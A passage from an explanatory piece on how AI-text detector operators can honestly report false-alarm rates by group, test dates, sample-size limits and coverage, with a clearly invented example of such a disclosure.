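| False alarms by group | The rate for each group at the threshold in use, with the number of innocent cases tested | The 2023 text detectors did well on American pupils and badly on TOEFL candidates |
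| Date of the last test | The date and the version of the detector | Evaders, tools and software all change |

Here is an invented example for a text detector: "In September 2026, outside testers examined version 4 at the threshold we use. They could see its decisions and had 20 attempts per essay. The detector missed 35% of AI-written essays. It wrongly flagged 3 of 3,000 essays by native speakers and 9 of 3,000 by non-native speakers. It checks only coursework that students submit online, which we estimate accounts for 60% of the cheating." A university could use this statement to decide whether to buy the detector and how to treat a flag, even though it sounds much less impressive than "99% accurate".

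Small tests can't support strong claims. A detector that made no mistakes on 91 essays by non-native speakers could still have a false alarm rate of up to about 3% for that group. A university that checked 10,000 honest essays by such students might then wrongly flag 300.

Coverage is usually the hardest item to supply. Without an independent survey like the one Australia's regulator ran, the operator should say that coverage is unknown and claim only that it catches a certain share of the violations it checks.
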